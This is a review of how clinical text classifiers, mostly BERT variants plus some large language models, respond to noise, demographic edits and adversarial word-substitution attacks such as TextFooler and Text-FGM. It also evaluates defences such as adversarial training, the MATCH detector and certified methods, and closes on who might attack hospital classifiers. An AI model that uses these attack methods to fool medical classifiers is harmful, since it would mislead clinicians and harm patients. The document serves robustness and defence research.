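Moradi, Blagec and Samwald (2021), in *Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text*, altered test texts in 16 ways without using the model to choose the changes. Seven of these changed characters, for example by dropping a letter, replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key or putting a word in capitals. The other nine changed words by abbreviating phrases or expanding abbreviations; repeating, deleting or reordering words; changing verb tenses; breaking subject-verb agreement; adding or removing a negation; and substituting synonyms.

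The main model was Bio-ClinicalBERT, which the paper calls ClinicalBERT. The table shows its score on unaltered text and the average number of points it lost across the kinds of noise. The first task uses abstracts of clinical trials, and the others use clinical text.

| Task | Unaltered | One character change | Four character changes | One word change | Four word changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
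| Finding the parts of a trial | 73.6 | 6.1 | 12.0 | 7.3 | 12.0 |
| Relations between problems and treatments | 73.2 | 4.5 | 10.1 | 5.6 | 10.6 |
| MedNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 82.4 | 6.3 | 12.2 | 6.2 | 11.2 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 83.7 | 8.1 | 13.1 | 8.5 | 13.4 |

The word-level directed attacks described earlier lowered the same model's MedNLI score by 16.3 points. Four undirected word changes lowered it by 11.2 points, about two thirds as much. The comparison is rough because the number of words the directed attacks changed is unknown, but it suggests that on short texts, careless writing can cause a large part of the drop that directed attacks cause.

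Some of the most harmful changes on MedNLI are common in real notes. Common misspellings lowered scores by 8.4 points, abbreviations and changes of letter case by 7.2 each, and repeated words by 3.4. Bio-ClinicalBERT is case-sensitive, so it tokenizes "NASAL" and "nasal" differently.

Most of these changes do not alter the meaning. Ten people with medical training judged 30 samples of the milder kinds, and a majority found 87% of them understandable and unchanged in meaning. But only 30% of 20 samples kept their meaning after deletion, negation, reordering or synonym replacement. For those four kinds of change, Moradi and colleagues checked the test samples by hand, discarded the meaningless ones and corrected any label that no longer fitted.

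ClinicalELMo, a recurrent network that builds its word vectors from letters, lost less than Bio-ClinicalBERT to a single character change on all four tasks (4.7 points on MedNLI, for example). This fits the idea that BERT does worse when a misspelled word splits into unfamiliar pieces. However, ClinicalELMo started from lower scores and was still less accurate than Bio-ClinicalBERT after the change.

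Each error probably matters less in a long document. In Raja and Tuwani's test on discharge summaries, misspelling randomly chosen words had little effect on a convolutional network's performance. The simulations also don't match the error rate of any particular hospital, so they can't predict how many of its notes a classifier would get wrong.

### Changing the patient's age, gender or ethnicity

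Notes also vary because patients differ. In *What Do You See in this Patient?*, van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2022) edited 9,829 admission notes from MIMIC-III to change one patient characteristic at a time, for example making every patient female or 73 years old, and left the rest of the text unchanged. They then compared average predictions across the edited versions for three BERT models they had fine-tuned to predict death in hospital and diagnoses at discharge: BioBERT, PubMedBERT (pretrained from scratch on research papers) and CORe (BioBERT with further pretraining on patient outcomes).

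The table shows the average predicted risk of death.

| Version of the notes | BioBERT | CORe | PubMedBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 11.9% | 23.9% | 33.5% |
| Male | 12.1% | 24.5% | 33.3% |
| Transgender | 11.7% | 22.9% | 32.6% |
| Ethnicity not mentioned | 12.0% | 24.3% | 33.3% |
| White | 11.9% | 23.5% | 32.9% |
| African American | 11.6% | 23.9% | 32.9% |

These shifts are small, at most 1.6 points, but they are averages. Predictions for individual patients may have changed more, since a rise for one cancels a fall for another, and the paper does not report how many predictions crossed a cut-off. The choice of model mattered far more. For the same patients, PubMedBERT predicted almost three times the risk that BioBERT did, although the two ranked patients by risk about equally well (AUCs of 0.84 and 0.83).

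The patterns were clearer in the predicted diagnoses. PubMedBERT, the most accurate model, was also the most sensitive to gender and ethnicity. It lowered the probability of most diagnoses when a note described the patient as transgender, a description that occurred only seven times in the training data. CORe and BioBERT lowered the probability of many diagnoses for African American patients, which could lead doctors to order fewer tests for them.

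Van Aken and colleagues measured only whether predictions changed, and did not try to decide which changes were mistakes. Age and gender are real risk factors for some diseases, and the recorded outcomes may themselves reflect unequal treatment. But it is hard to defend the models giving 73-year-olds a higher risk of irregular heartbeat than 74-year-olds. They apparently did so because they had learned about each number separately, without treating the two ages as close together.

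BioBERT had a different problem with age. Its predicted risk of death hardly changed between ages 18 and 89, and rose only for patients over 90. This insensitivity to age would look like stability in a robustness test.

### Two opposite faults

In this invented example, a classifier flags patients whose notes show a severely weakened heart. The notes include the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. A healthy heart pumps out more than half.

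| Version of the note | Correct answer | Predicted probability | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "72-year-old man with shortness of breath, treated for heart failure. Echo showed an ejection fraction of 20%. Home on furosemide." | Flag | 0.58 | Flag |
| "72M with SOB, treated for HF. Echo: EF 20%. Home on furosemide." | Flag | 0.41 | No flag |
| "72-year-old man with shortness of breath, treated for heart failure. Home on furosemide." | No flag | 0.57 | Flag |

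The second version reports the same facts in the shorthand many doctors use, yet the answer changes. This is oversensitivity, the fault that word-substitution attacks search for. The third version omits the only evidence that the heart is severely weakened, yet the probability barely changes, which is insensitivity. Both faults could arise here because the classifier relies on the phrases "shortness of breath" and "heart failure" and makes little use of the measurement.

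A classifier can do well on a test for one fault because it has the other. For example, a classifier that flagged every patient would be useless, but its attack success rate would be zero because no rewording could change its answer. A hospital therefore needs to test both whether answers stay the same when only the wording changes and whether they change when an important fact does. The second test takes care because, if a note reports a finding twice, deleting one mention should not change the answer.

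### Alzheimer's disease and the missing information

*Robustness and Sensitivity of BERT Models Predicting Alzheimer's Disease from Text* (Novikova, 2021) tested for both faults. Novikova fine-tuned BERT on transcripts of people describing a picture, not on clinical notes. She then altered the transcripts of 48 other speakers, half of whom had Alzheimer's disease.

Some alterations kept the meaning, at least in principle. She replaced 10% to 90% of the words with synonyms or with words that had similar vectors, or translated the text into German and back. Other alterations removed signs that clinicians look for. People with Alzheimer's disease tend to pause differently and to mention fewer of the picture's subjects, objects, places and actions (its "information units"), so she deleted either every "um" and "uh" or the information units.

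The table gives the number of speakers BERT classified correctly, calculated from the rates in the paper.

| Change to the transcripts | With Alzheimer's (of 24) | Without (of 24) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 21 | 83% |
| Synonyms for 10% of words | 21 | 16 | 77% |
| Translation to German and back | 18 | 18 | 75% |
| "Um" and "uh" deleted | 19 | 21 | 83% |
| All information units deleted | 23 | 16 | 81% |

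Novikova concludes that BERT is robust to natural variation in wording but not sensitive enough to the loss of clinically important information. The results support each claim only weakly. Replacing up to 40% of the words with synonyms lowered accuracy by 6 to 8 points, and deleting information units lowered it by 2 to 8. Neither effect was statistically significant, and with 48 speakers, an 8-point drop means four more mistakes.

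Accuracy also hides the effect of removing the information units. BERT labelled five more healthy speakers as having Alzheimer's disease and correctly identified four more patients, so accuracy barely changed. Labelling more speakers as patients is a reasonable response, because a healthy speaker's description resembles a patient's once its content is removed.

However, replacing a tenth of the words with synonyms also made BERT misclassify five more healthy speakers, so it seems to have reacted about as strongly to changed wording as to lost content. Deleting the pauses provides better evidence of insensitivity, since it changed none of the totals.

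### Which words move a readmission model?

In *Language Model Classifier Aligns Better with Physician Word Sensitivity than XGBoost*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2022) asked whether models that predict readmission respond to the words doctors consider important. They fine-tuned Bio-ClinicalBERT and trained boosted decision trees on discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. The trees used word counts weighted to favour words found in few notes.

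For each of 49 words, they replaced its first occurrence in a note with 15 other words in turn. Five were random, five were very common, and a masked language model proposed the other five. The word's sensitivity score is the average size of the change in predicted probability:

$$s(u) = \text{average of } |f(x) - f(x')|$$

Here $u$ is the word, $x$ is a note that contains it, $x'$ is the note after the replacement and $f$ is the model's predicted probability. The replacements were often unrelated to the original word, so a large change in the prediction may be appropriate.

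| Word replaced | Average change, Bio-ClinicalBERT | Average change, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Hypoglycemia | 2.58 points | 0.04 points |
| Fall | 2.11 points | 0.33 points |
| Ulcer | 1.11 points | 0.03 points |
| Patient | 0.51 points | 0.03 points |
| Labor | 0.39 points | 0.00 points |

The test on lung descriptions lacked this kind of measurement. On real discharge summaries, changing one word moved BERT's output about 6 times as far as a tree model's for "fall" and about 60 times as far for "hypoglycemia". Cao and colleagues warn against comparing the raw figures, because the two models' probabilities may cover different ranges. They trained BERT to give extra weight to the rare readmissions, which tends to raise its probabilities. If the trees had no such weighting, most of their probabilities would be close to the 6% readmission rate and have less room to move. The zero for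 "labor" also fits the earlier point that a tree model's score can stay the same when a word changes.

BERT's predictions moved more than the trees' did, but the words that moved them most were more sensible. Three clinicians rated how much each of the 49 words matters for readmission. The rank correlation with their ratings was 0.58 for BERT and 0.13 for the trees, where 1 is perfect agreement. Both the clinicians and BERT ranked "dementia" near the top, whereas the trees responded more to "increase" and "prescribed". BERT's ranking still had some oddities, such as placing "diabetes" below "tablet".

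The two models then scored 45,120 notes from NYU Langone Health, a different hospital system, without further training. The trees had been slightly better on MIMIC-III, with an AUC of 0.715 against 0.700 for BERT. On the New York notes, their AUC fell to 0.605 and BERT's fell to 0.633. Cao and colleagues take this as partial confirmation that the trees relied on misleading words. A single pair of models can't establish that link, but a hospital that chose the simpler trees because one-word changes affected their predictions less could have ended up with the model that performed worse on another hospital's notes.

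### Do large language models reduce the problem?

Larger language models handle spelling errors better than smaller ones, but their answers still change with the wording, and they often fail to notice missing information. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested general tasks in several languages and found that a 10% rate of typing errors reduced performance by 9.9% in small versions of Google's Gemma and by 3.7% in large versions.

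In the only direct comparison with BERT on health text, the larger models had no clear advantage. In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested GPT, Llama and BlueBERT, a medical version of BERT. All the models identified emotions in tweets and sorted medical abstracts by disease, and GPT and Llama also answered questions about medical notes. The texts contained typing errors, similar-sounding words ("decease" for "disease") or missing words, at three levels of severity.

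Performance improved or fell by less than 5% in 151 of 270 comparisons. It fell by more than half in 15 comparisons, 12 of them with GPT, three with Llama and none with BlueBERT. The table covers the two classification tasks, which all three models performed.

| Model | Stable or improved | Fell by 5% to 50% | Fell by more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueBERT | 44 | 28 | 0 |
| Llama | 34 | 35 | 3 |
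| GPT | 36 | 24 | 12 |

Joshi and colleagues trained BlueBERT on each task but gave the other two models only five examples in the prompt, so the comparison partly reflects this difference in training. The 72 comparisons per model are also not independent, because accuracy, precision, recall and the F-score each count separately and one bad result can appear four times.

Missing words did more harm than misspelled or misheard ones. Some of the apparent improvements under noise were actually failures. One abstract about gallbladder cancer had the official label "digestive system disease". A language model classified it as "neoplasm", meaning a tumour, which is medically reasonable but counts as an error. When the noise altered "carcinoma" or "cancer", the model switched to the official label and its score went up, even though it had missed the abstract's central fact, the cancer.

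Even strong models make more mistakes with numbers in clinical notes than in structured data. Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, gave 17 models the same vital signs as structured data and in wording taken from real patient notes. GPT-5 could still find a single value in the notes (98.8%, down from 100% with structured data). But its accuracy fell from 86.7% to 72.2% when it had to find the time of, say, the highest reading, and from 78.6% to 62.2% when it had to count the readings that met a condition.

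Part of that fall may come from faulty notes. A check of 100 converted samples found errors in four, and one wrong reading in a long record is enough to make a count wrong. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate test by taking one fixed sentence pattern and changing only its form. Abbreviating the names of the vital signs and dropping the units caused most of the errors, while changing the punctuation made almost no difference.

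The tone of a patient's message can also change a model's advice. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages and asked GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and a medical model whether the patient could manage at home. Typing errors changed the advice 7.0 percentage points more often than asking the same question again did, and extra spaces 6.4 points more often. Colourful language, with exclamations and words such as "really", had the largest effect, at 12.9 points. Averaged over all the alterations, the models wrongly advised home care about 4 points more often.

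In a separate test on diagnosis, accuracy fell by about 7 points. On written cases, it fell by 7.0 points with typing errors, 8.0 with capital letters and 7.7 with a change of the patient's gender. Such different edits would not normally cause such similar losses, so a shared step in preparing or scoring the altered texts may explain part of the fall.

Doctors might react to tone as well, so a fair test needs a human comparison. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four language models with 36 medical students who answered the same questions. It concludes that the models were more sensitive than the students to gender and style, while the students were more sensitive to summaries and simulated conversations. The first finding relies on mutual information, a poor measure here. It captures how well the answer to the original text predicts the answer to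 the altered one, and it is low for any model that nearly always gives the same answer. These models almost never recommended home care, and a model that never recommended it would score zero even though its answer never changed.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) provides better evidence. One of its analyses includes only cases in which most clinicians gave the same verdict before and after the rewording. In these cases, colourful language still lowered the accuracy of the language model Qwen from 78.5% to 67.1% on the question of home care. A change in the medical facts is unlikely to explain the drop, because the clinicians' verdict stayed the same.

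Language models also remain insensitive to some changes in clinical text. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026), removing evidence that arrived later in a case barely changed how well models sorted patients by urgency. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), eight versions of a model that checks clinical notes for errors scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling a note with an added or altered fact from the correct one, where 0.5 is chance. They scored 0.50 to 0.63 when the error was a missing fact.

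*Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (2026) found the two faults in different models. It tested a BERT model and a large language model on working out the timing of events in clinical notes, and both could decline to answer. BERT stopped answering altogether when a mask hid a time cue. This may not have been appropriate caution, because BERT also almost stopped answering when the text was intact and only a one-sentence omission notice had been added at the end. It answered all 89 of those notes without the notice, with 84% accuracy, and only three with it.

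The large language model usually still answered when the cue was hidden. It answered 85% of the 421 affected notes when they were complete and 79% when the cue was missing, but its accuracy on the notes it answered fell from 78% to 48%. Replacing BERT with the larger model would have made this system insensitive instead of oversensitive.

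## Which defences help, and what do they cost?

Several defences make BERT harder to fool, but the largest reported gains come from tests that used non-clinical text or may have reused old adversarial examples. On real discharge summaries, a detector named MATCH caught just over 60% of the summaries that a word-changing attack had altered and wrongly flagged 20% of the unaltered ones.

### Training on altered examples

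Adversarial training adds altered examples to the training data and keeps their original labels. If a note about heart failure contains "swelling", the classifier is also trained on a copy that replaces the word with "puffiness" or "sweling" and has the same label.

Moradi and Samwald tried this on the four medical models they had attacked. They ran their attacks on the training texts, mixed the results with the originals and fine-tuned each model again. They did this once with altered characters, once with altered words and once with both. The table shows the average gain in points over all tasks and models, calculated from the paper's results.

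| Altered texts added to training | Gain on adversarial examples | Gain on unaltered texts |
|---|---|---|
| Characters only | 11.5 | 1.3 |
| Words only | 9.2 | 2.7 |
| Both | 13.2 | 3.3 |
| Average of the three | 11.3 | 2.4 |

The attacks had lowered scores by about 20 points, so training on both kinds of change recovered about two thirds of the loss.

Accuracy on ordinary text rose with this defence, although defences often lower it. Moradi and Samwald think the altered texts act as extra training data. The results fit this idea, because the gain was largest (3.9 points) on the task with 675 training examples and smallest (2.3 points) on the one with 190,000. Random synonyms and typing errors might have raised accuracy just as much, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

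Araujo and colleagues did the same for models that find the names of chemicals and diseases. They trained a separate model for each kind of change, then tested it on unaltered text and on text altered in the same way. The table shows F-scores on altered text for the model pretrained on PubMed alone.

| Terms | Change | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Synonyms | 0.74 | 0.89 |
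| Chemicals | Keyboard errors | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Chemicals | Swapped letters | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Diseases | Synonyms | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Diseases | Keyboard errors | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| Diseases | Swapped letters | 0.44 | 0.76 |

Scores on unaltered text stayed within about two points of their original level. However, the gains on synonyms are probably overstated. Araujo and colleagues replaced each name with its closest term in a thesaurus, so a name that appears in both the training and test texts would usually get the same replacement in both. The model could have memorised these replacements without learning anything about other synonyms.

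In Araujo and colleagues' experiments on sentence similarity, adversarial training lowered the correlation with human ratings on unaltered pairs from 0.83 to between 0.57 and 0.79 in five of six cases. This contradicts their conclusion that adversarial training has no significant effect on the original tasks. The dataset has only 100 pairs, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

### Old examples or a new attack?

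An attack is a search for the weak points of a specific model. In the worked example about heart failure, it chose "puffiness" because that word did the most damage of the three candidates. Retraining might correct the model's response to "puffiness" but leave "inflammation" as the new weak point, which only a new search against the retrained model would find.

Moradi and Samwald describe testing the retrained models on the adversarial examples their attacks had generated, and measure the gain against the scores from the first round. They do not say that they ran a new search.

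Old adversarial examples can also stop fooling a model for reasons unrelated to the defence. In Jin and colleagues' tests, BERT correctly classified about 90% of the film reviews that had fooled a convolutional network. A medical model fine-tuned again on the same unaltered texts, from a different random starting point, might also get some of the old examples right. Moradi and Samwald would need that comparison to show how much of the 11.3 points came from adversarial training.

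Jin and colleagues attacked BERT again after adversarial training. Its after-attack accuracy on film reviews rose from 11.5% to 18.7%, but TextFooler still fooled the model on most reviews. Hauser and colleagues got better results with extra training on reworded texts, which can be produced without running an attack, though TextFooler still succeeded 52% of the time on news.

The missing test on medical text would be easy to run. Moradi and Samwald have published their retrained BioMed-RoBERTa models for all five tasks, so another team could attack them without training anything.

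### Altering vectors instead of words

Adversarial training with real words is slow because each altered text requires its own search. A faster method changes the word vectors directly. It calculates the gradient $g$, the direction in which a small change would most increase the model's error, and moves the text's vectors $v$ a short distance $\epsilon$ that way:

$$v_{\text{adv}} = v + \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

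The model then trains on both the original and the shifted vectors. The shifted vectors usually match no real word, so it is unclear how well this training prepares the model for synonyms.

In *RanAT4BIE*, Chen, Lv and Su (2025) tested a version on biomedical text that requires less computation. They shifted the vectors in a randomly chosen half of the training batches and trained normally on the rest. If running the model forwards takes one unit of computation and computing the gradient takes two, ordinary training takes three units per batch and the single-step method takes six. Shifting only half the batches lowers the average to 4.5, a saving of 25%. For methods that refine each shift over several steps, the saving would be 37.5% with three steps and would approach 50% as the number of steps grows. These savings are theoretical, because Chen and colleagues did not report training times.

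They used PubMedBERT on six datasets, four for finding the names of chemicals, diseases and genes and two for classifying the relations between substances. The average F-score was 85.1 with ordinary training, 85.8 with full adversarial training and 85.9 with the random version. (The paper's two results tables disagree about full adversarial training on one dataset by up to two points. These averages use the lower figures.)

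Chen and colleagues conclude that the method improves robustness, but they tested it only on unaltered text and ran no attacks. Their results support the narrower claim that it slightly improves accuracy on such text and takes less computation than full adversarial training.

### How do general defences compare?

Some of the methods that Chen and colleagues used have done poorly against real attacks. In their 2025 benchmark, Wang and Lin trained BERT with seven published defences and one of their own, then attacked each model with TextFooler and TextBugger. The table shows percentage accuracy on film reviews for some of these defences. PGD and FreeLB both shift word vectors in several steps. Training times are multiples of ordinary training time, measured on RoBERTa.

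| Defence | Clean accuracy | After TextFooler | After TextBugger | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 6.6 | 28.1 | 1 |
| PGD | 92.6 | 8.7 | 34.3 | 6.3 |
| FreeLB | 92.0 | 8.6 | 31.8 | 2.6 |
| Label smoothing | 91.8 | 12.3 | 39.2 | 1.1 |
| Temperature scaling in training | 91.7 | 41.6 | 50.9 | 1.1 |
| Wang and Lin's variant | 91.8 | 43.3 | 53.3 | 1.1 |

PGD took more than six times as long to train and gained two points against TextFooler. The random version would probably do no better, since it applies the same kind of shift half as often.

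Label smoothing takes less compute and is a little more effective. It trains the model towards, say, 90% confidence in the correct label instead of 100%, which discourages extreme confidence scores.

Temperature scaling appears to be far better than either, but this result needs another check. During training, the method divides the model's raw scores by 10 before turning them into probabilities, so the model has to learn raw scores ten times as far apart to reach the same confidence. If the finished classifier runs without the division, it will be extremely overconfident, and in Raina and colleagues' experiments such overconfidence prevented TextFooler from identifying the important words.

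Raina and colleagues proposed this defence as a source of genuine robustness, and they also recommend recalibrating a model's scores before attacking it. Wang and Lin don't report recalibrating, so part of the rise from 6.6% to 41.6% may not be genuine robustness.

Their own variant raises the temperature when the model is less certain, but on a task with two labels the temperature rises only from 10 to about 10.4, so the two methods are almost the same.

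The benchmark contains no medical text, and most of its datasets consist of single sentences or sentence pairs. Even if the results are taken at face value, BERT with the best defence still misclassifies more than half of the attacked reviews.

### Removing the words a model depends on

Another defence is to remove the words an attacker would exploit. Fatehi and colleagues tried this in *Towards Adversarial Attacks for Clinical Document Classification*, after their convolutional network for pathology reports failed when they added "breast breast breast" to the end of each report. They removed the names of all 25 cancer types from the reports and retrained the network. They chose words that the network relied on too heavily and could do without.

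| Test reports | F-score, original network | F-score, network trained without the names |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.962 | 0.954 |
| "Breast" added three times at the end | 0.234 | 0.954 |
| "Breast", "sarcoma" and "leukemia/lymphoma" misspelled | 0.923 | 0.958 |
| All names replaced with "breast" | 0.377 | 0.958 |

With the defence, the classifier made about ten more errors on 1,272 unaltered reports. Accuracy fell so little because a pathology report gives many other clues to the type of cancer, such as the tissue, the operation and the appearance of the cells.

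The defence was almost certain to pass this test, however, because every attack added or changed only words that the new network no longer used. An attacker might do better with a related word such as "mammary", which was not on the list. On unaltered reports, an F-score that gives every cancer type equal weight fell from 0.940 to 0.924, although Fatehi and colleagues conclude that the filter helps the network recognise rare cancers.

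A hospital could use the same filter with BERT by deleting the listed words before passing the note to the model. This would suit tasks with plenty of redundant evidence. It would be a poor choice for detecting a severely weakened heart, because a single measurement may be the only evidence in the note.

### Checking the note against other records

MATCH looks for altered notes without changing the classifier. In *Utilizing Multimodal Feature Consistency to Detect Adversarial Examples on Clinical Summaries*, Wang, Park and colleagues (2020) designed it for a ClinicalBERT model that predicts readmission within 30 days from MIMIC-III discharge summaries. They reasoned that an attacker who can change the summary probably cannot also change the patient's other records to match.

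The other records are 90 vital signs and laboratory measurements from the last 120 hours before discharge. A separate network, part recurrent and part convolutional, learns to predict readmission from these numbers. MATCH takes the internal vector that each model produces just before its answer. Two further small networks, $p_1$ and $p_2$, convert these vectors to a common form, and training on unaltered records brings each patient's two vectors close together. MATCH then flags a summary if the distance between them exceeds a threshold $\delta$:

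$$\lVert p_1(\text{summary}) - p_2(\text{measurements}) \rVert > \delta$$

A low threshold catches more altered summaries but also flags more genuine ones.

Wang and colleagues attacked the summaries in two ways. Text-FGM, a white-box attack, shifts the vector of an important word in the direction that most increases the model's error, then substitutes the real word closest to the new vector. It succeeded almost 80% of the time when it could change 8% of the words. The other attack, DeepWordBug, changes letters. The experiment is a third test of word changes in whole clinical documents, alongside those on patient notes and X-ray reports, and the only one of the three to involve readmission.

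When up to 16% of the words were changed, MATCH detected more than 60% of the altered summaries, with a false positive rate of 20% for Text-FGM and 30% for DeepWordBug. Adding a spelling checker made detection of DeepWordBug almost perfect, because misspelling 16% of the words leaves far more errors than even a clinical note usually contains. A spelling checker would be less effective against Raja and Tuwani's letter attack on discharge summaries, which changed less than 3% of the text.

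MATCH's false alarms would be a serious problem in a hospital. Suppose attackers had altered 100 of 10,000 summaries. At its rates for Text-FGM, MATCH would flag about 60 altered summaries and 1,980 unaltered ones, so only about 3% of its warnings would be correct.

Wang and colleagues also compared MATCH with adversarial training. Because readmission has only two labels, they reversed the classifier's prediction whenever MATCH flagged a summary. The table shows accuracy under Text-FGM. Without an attack, the classifier was 67.2% accurate.

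| Words changed, at most | No defence | Adversarial training | MATCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 48.3% | 47.1% | 52.2% |
| 8% | 45.0% | 46.4% | 52.3% |
| 16% | 40.7% | 43.5% | 52.5% |

MATCH did best at every level, but random guessing would be right about half the time. Adversarial training gained less than three points and slightly reduced performance at the lowest level. This result is much poorer than Moradi and Samwald's, and it comes from a BERT classifier of real clinical notes.

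These accuracies don't fit the success rate of almost 80%. A fall from 67.2% to 45.0% means the attack reversed only a third of the correct answers. The table may combine altered and unaltered summaries, but the paper does not explain the difference.

MATCH also depends on the summary and the measurements agreeing. A patient with normal blood tests may live alone and struggle to take medication, which only the summary would mention. The measurements predicted readmission only weakly, with an AUC of 0.65 compared with 0.77 for the summaries (0.5 is chance). Wang and colleagues also did not test an attacker who knows about MATCH and chooses words that keep the two vectors close.

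### Guarantees over a set of synonyms

All of these defences could fail against a better search. A certified defence aims to rule that out by proving that no combination of allowed replacements can change the answer.

Suppose a note contains "severe swelling in both legs", and the allowed replacements are "marked" and "serious" for "severe", "edema" and "puffiness" for "swelling", and "limbs" for "legs". Including the original wording, the note has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 versions. If the classifier gives all 18 the same label, the note is certified for this list. Longer notes have too many versions to check one by one, so a practical method has to calculate how much the classifier's output could change in the worst case.

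Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, do this with a growth bound matrix. Each entry $M_j$ is an upper limit on how fast the model's output $F$ can change when one number in its input changes. If a replacement changes the $j$th number by $\delta_j$, then

$$|F(x') - F(x)| \le \sum_j M_j\,|\delta_j|$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that the log-odds of heart failure are 1.2 and two numbers represent each word. Changing "swelling" to "puffiness" changes those numbers by 0.3 and 0.1, and the corresponding matrix entries are 2 and 1. The log-odds can then move by at most 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.7, so they stay above zero and the label cannot change. If replacing "severe" as well could move them by another 0.6, the limit would rise to 1.3 and the guarantee would fail. There might still be no successful attack, because the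 log-odds may move less than the limit.

Bouri and Saoud add the sum of the matrix entries to the training loss, which makes the model less sensitive to changes in its input. They compare this with interval bound propagation, an older certified method that tracks the highest and lowest values each part of the network could take. The table shows accuracy on film reviews before and after PWWS, an attack that replaces words with WordNet synonyms.

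| Model | Training | Clean accuracy | After-attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Ordinary | 89.7% | 0.6% |
| Convolutional network | Interval bounds | 81.7% | 75.9% |
| Convolutional network | Growth bound matrix | 90.2% | 76.3% |
| Recurrent network | Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.2% |
| Recurrent network | Interval bounds | 77.6% | 67.5% |
| Recurrent network | Growth bound matrix | 89.6% | 76.8% |

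The older method lowered clean accuracy by 8 to 12 points, and the new one did not reduce it on these reviews. On Yahoo questions, the new method lowered the recurrent network's clean accuracy by 1.7 points.

These results are strong, but they are not guarantees. Bouri and Saoud report a "certified" accuracy of 84.3% on film reviews, but this is the same as their accuracy after one particular attack, and another attack, PWWS, lowered accuracy further. They do not report how many reviews the inequality protects from a change of label. For the recurrent network, they calculate the matrix only for the final step in each direction, so it does not limit the effect of a word in the middle of the text.

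The guarantee is weaker still for BERT. Bouri and Saoud fed vectors from a frozen BERT into another network and applied the matrix only to that network. Under attack by TextFooler, this combination had 90.6% accuracy on 500 film reviews, compared with 10.3% for ordinary BERT. But replacing one word can change every vector that BERT produces, and the matrix doesn't limit those changes. The high accuracy could reflect real robustness, or it could mean that the model's output scores change too little to guide TextFooler's search.

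Randomised methods can provide guarantees for BERT itself, because they treat the classifier as a black box. RanMASK, one of the methods in Bouri and Saoud's comparison, hides a random selection of words, classifies many such copies of the text, and takes a vote. Suppose a note has 100 words, each copy shows only 10 of them, and an attacker has replaced three. The chance that a copy shows none of the three is

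$$\frac{90 \times 89 \times 88}{100 \times 99 \times 98} \approx 0.73$$

Replacing three words can change at most 27% of the votes. If the correct label had 80%, it keeps at least 53% and still wins, whatever the new words are. In practice, the method estimates the votes from a sample and has to allow for sampling error. The drawback is that the hospital must run the classifier many times for every note, and the classifier has to work with most of the words hidden.

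The guarantee covers only a limited number of changed words, but TextFooler has no such limit. In Bouri and Saoud's comparison, RanMASK's accuracy fell from 93.2% on clean text to 22.0% under TextFooler. The accuracy of Text-CRS, a newer randomised method, fell from 91.5% to 84.4%.

None of these results comes from clinical notes, where the list of synonyms would also be a problem. A list based on general English might leave out "edema", and then the guarantee would not cover that word. It might also treat "mild" and "moderate" as synonyms. A certified classifier would then have to give the same answer for both, even when the difference should change the label.

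### Would a simpler model be a defence?

The best evidence for replacing BERT comes from the lung test, where TextFooler fooled the stacked ensemble only 5% of the time. That result is still in doubt because nobody has attacked the ensemble with a search suited to decision trees. Switching to a convolutional or recurrent network would probably increase vulnerability, because those networks are usually easier to fool than BERT.

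Replacing BERT with a simpler model may not reduce accuracy much. According to Fatehi and colleagues, convolutional networks match or beat BERT at sorting pathology reports, mainly because a few words determine the label and subtler relations between words hardly matter. But adding three words to a report could make their network misclassify it. Measuring accuracy at one hospital is also not enough, because the tree model for readmission lost more accuracy than BERT when Cao and colleagues tested both in New York.

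A hospital could instead run BERT and a tree model together and have a person review any note the two models classify differently. Adversarial examples made for one model often fail on another, so an attacker who had tested changes only against BERT would often trigger a review. An attacker able to query the combined system could search for words that fool both models, which should be harder but not impossible.

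This arrangement would also require reviews when nobody is attacking. If each model is right on 90% of notes and they make their mistakes independently, they will disagree on 18% of notes. In practice their mistakes would probably overlap, so fewer notes would need review, but both models would sometimes make the same mistake. The stacked ensemble contained no BERT model, so it does not show how well such a pair would work.

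## Would anyone attack a clinical classifier, and could they?

There appears to be no public record of a word-substitution attack on a clinical classifier in everyday use. Some people have a motive, usually money, and many of them write or edit the notes that a classifier processes. Their main obstacle is that they know little about the classifier. The most successful laboratory attacks often submit a thousand or more altered versions of a text and check the classifier's confidence after each one. Hospitals and insurers can make both steps difficult.

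### Who can change the words?

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) argues that health care is a likely place for adversarial examples to move from research into practice, because so much money depends on algorithms' decisions. Several groups can change a text before a classifier reads it. The table lists what each group might gain and could learn, though only the payment motive is well documented.

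| Who | What they control | Possible gain | What they can learn about the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | The wording of the note | Approval of a treatment, higher payment | Whether the insurer approves |
| Billing staff and coding vendors | The billing codes, and sometimes requests to reword a note | Higher payment, fewer refusals | Approvals and refusals across thousands of claims |
| Outside firms that transcribe or summarise | The text before it enters the record | Little, unless somebody pays or hacks them | Usually nothing |
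| Patients | Forms and descriptions of symptoms | A prescription or an earlier appointment | The outcome of their own case |

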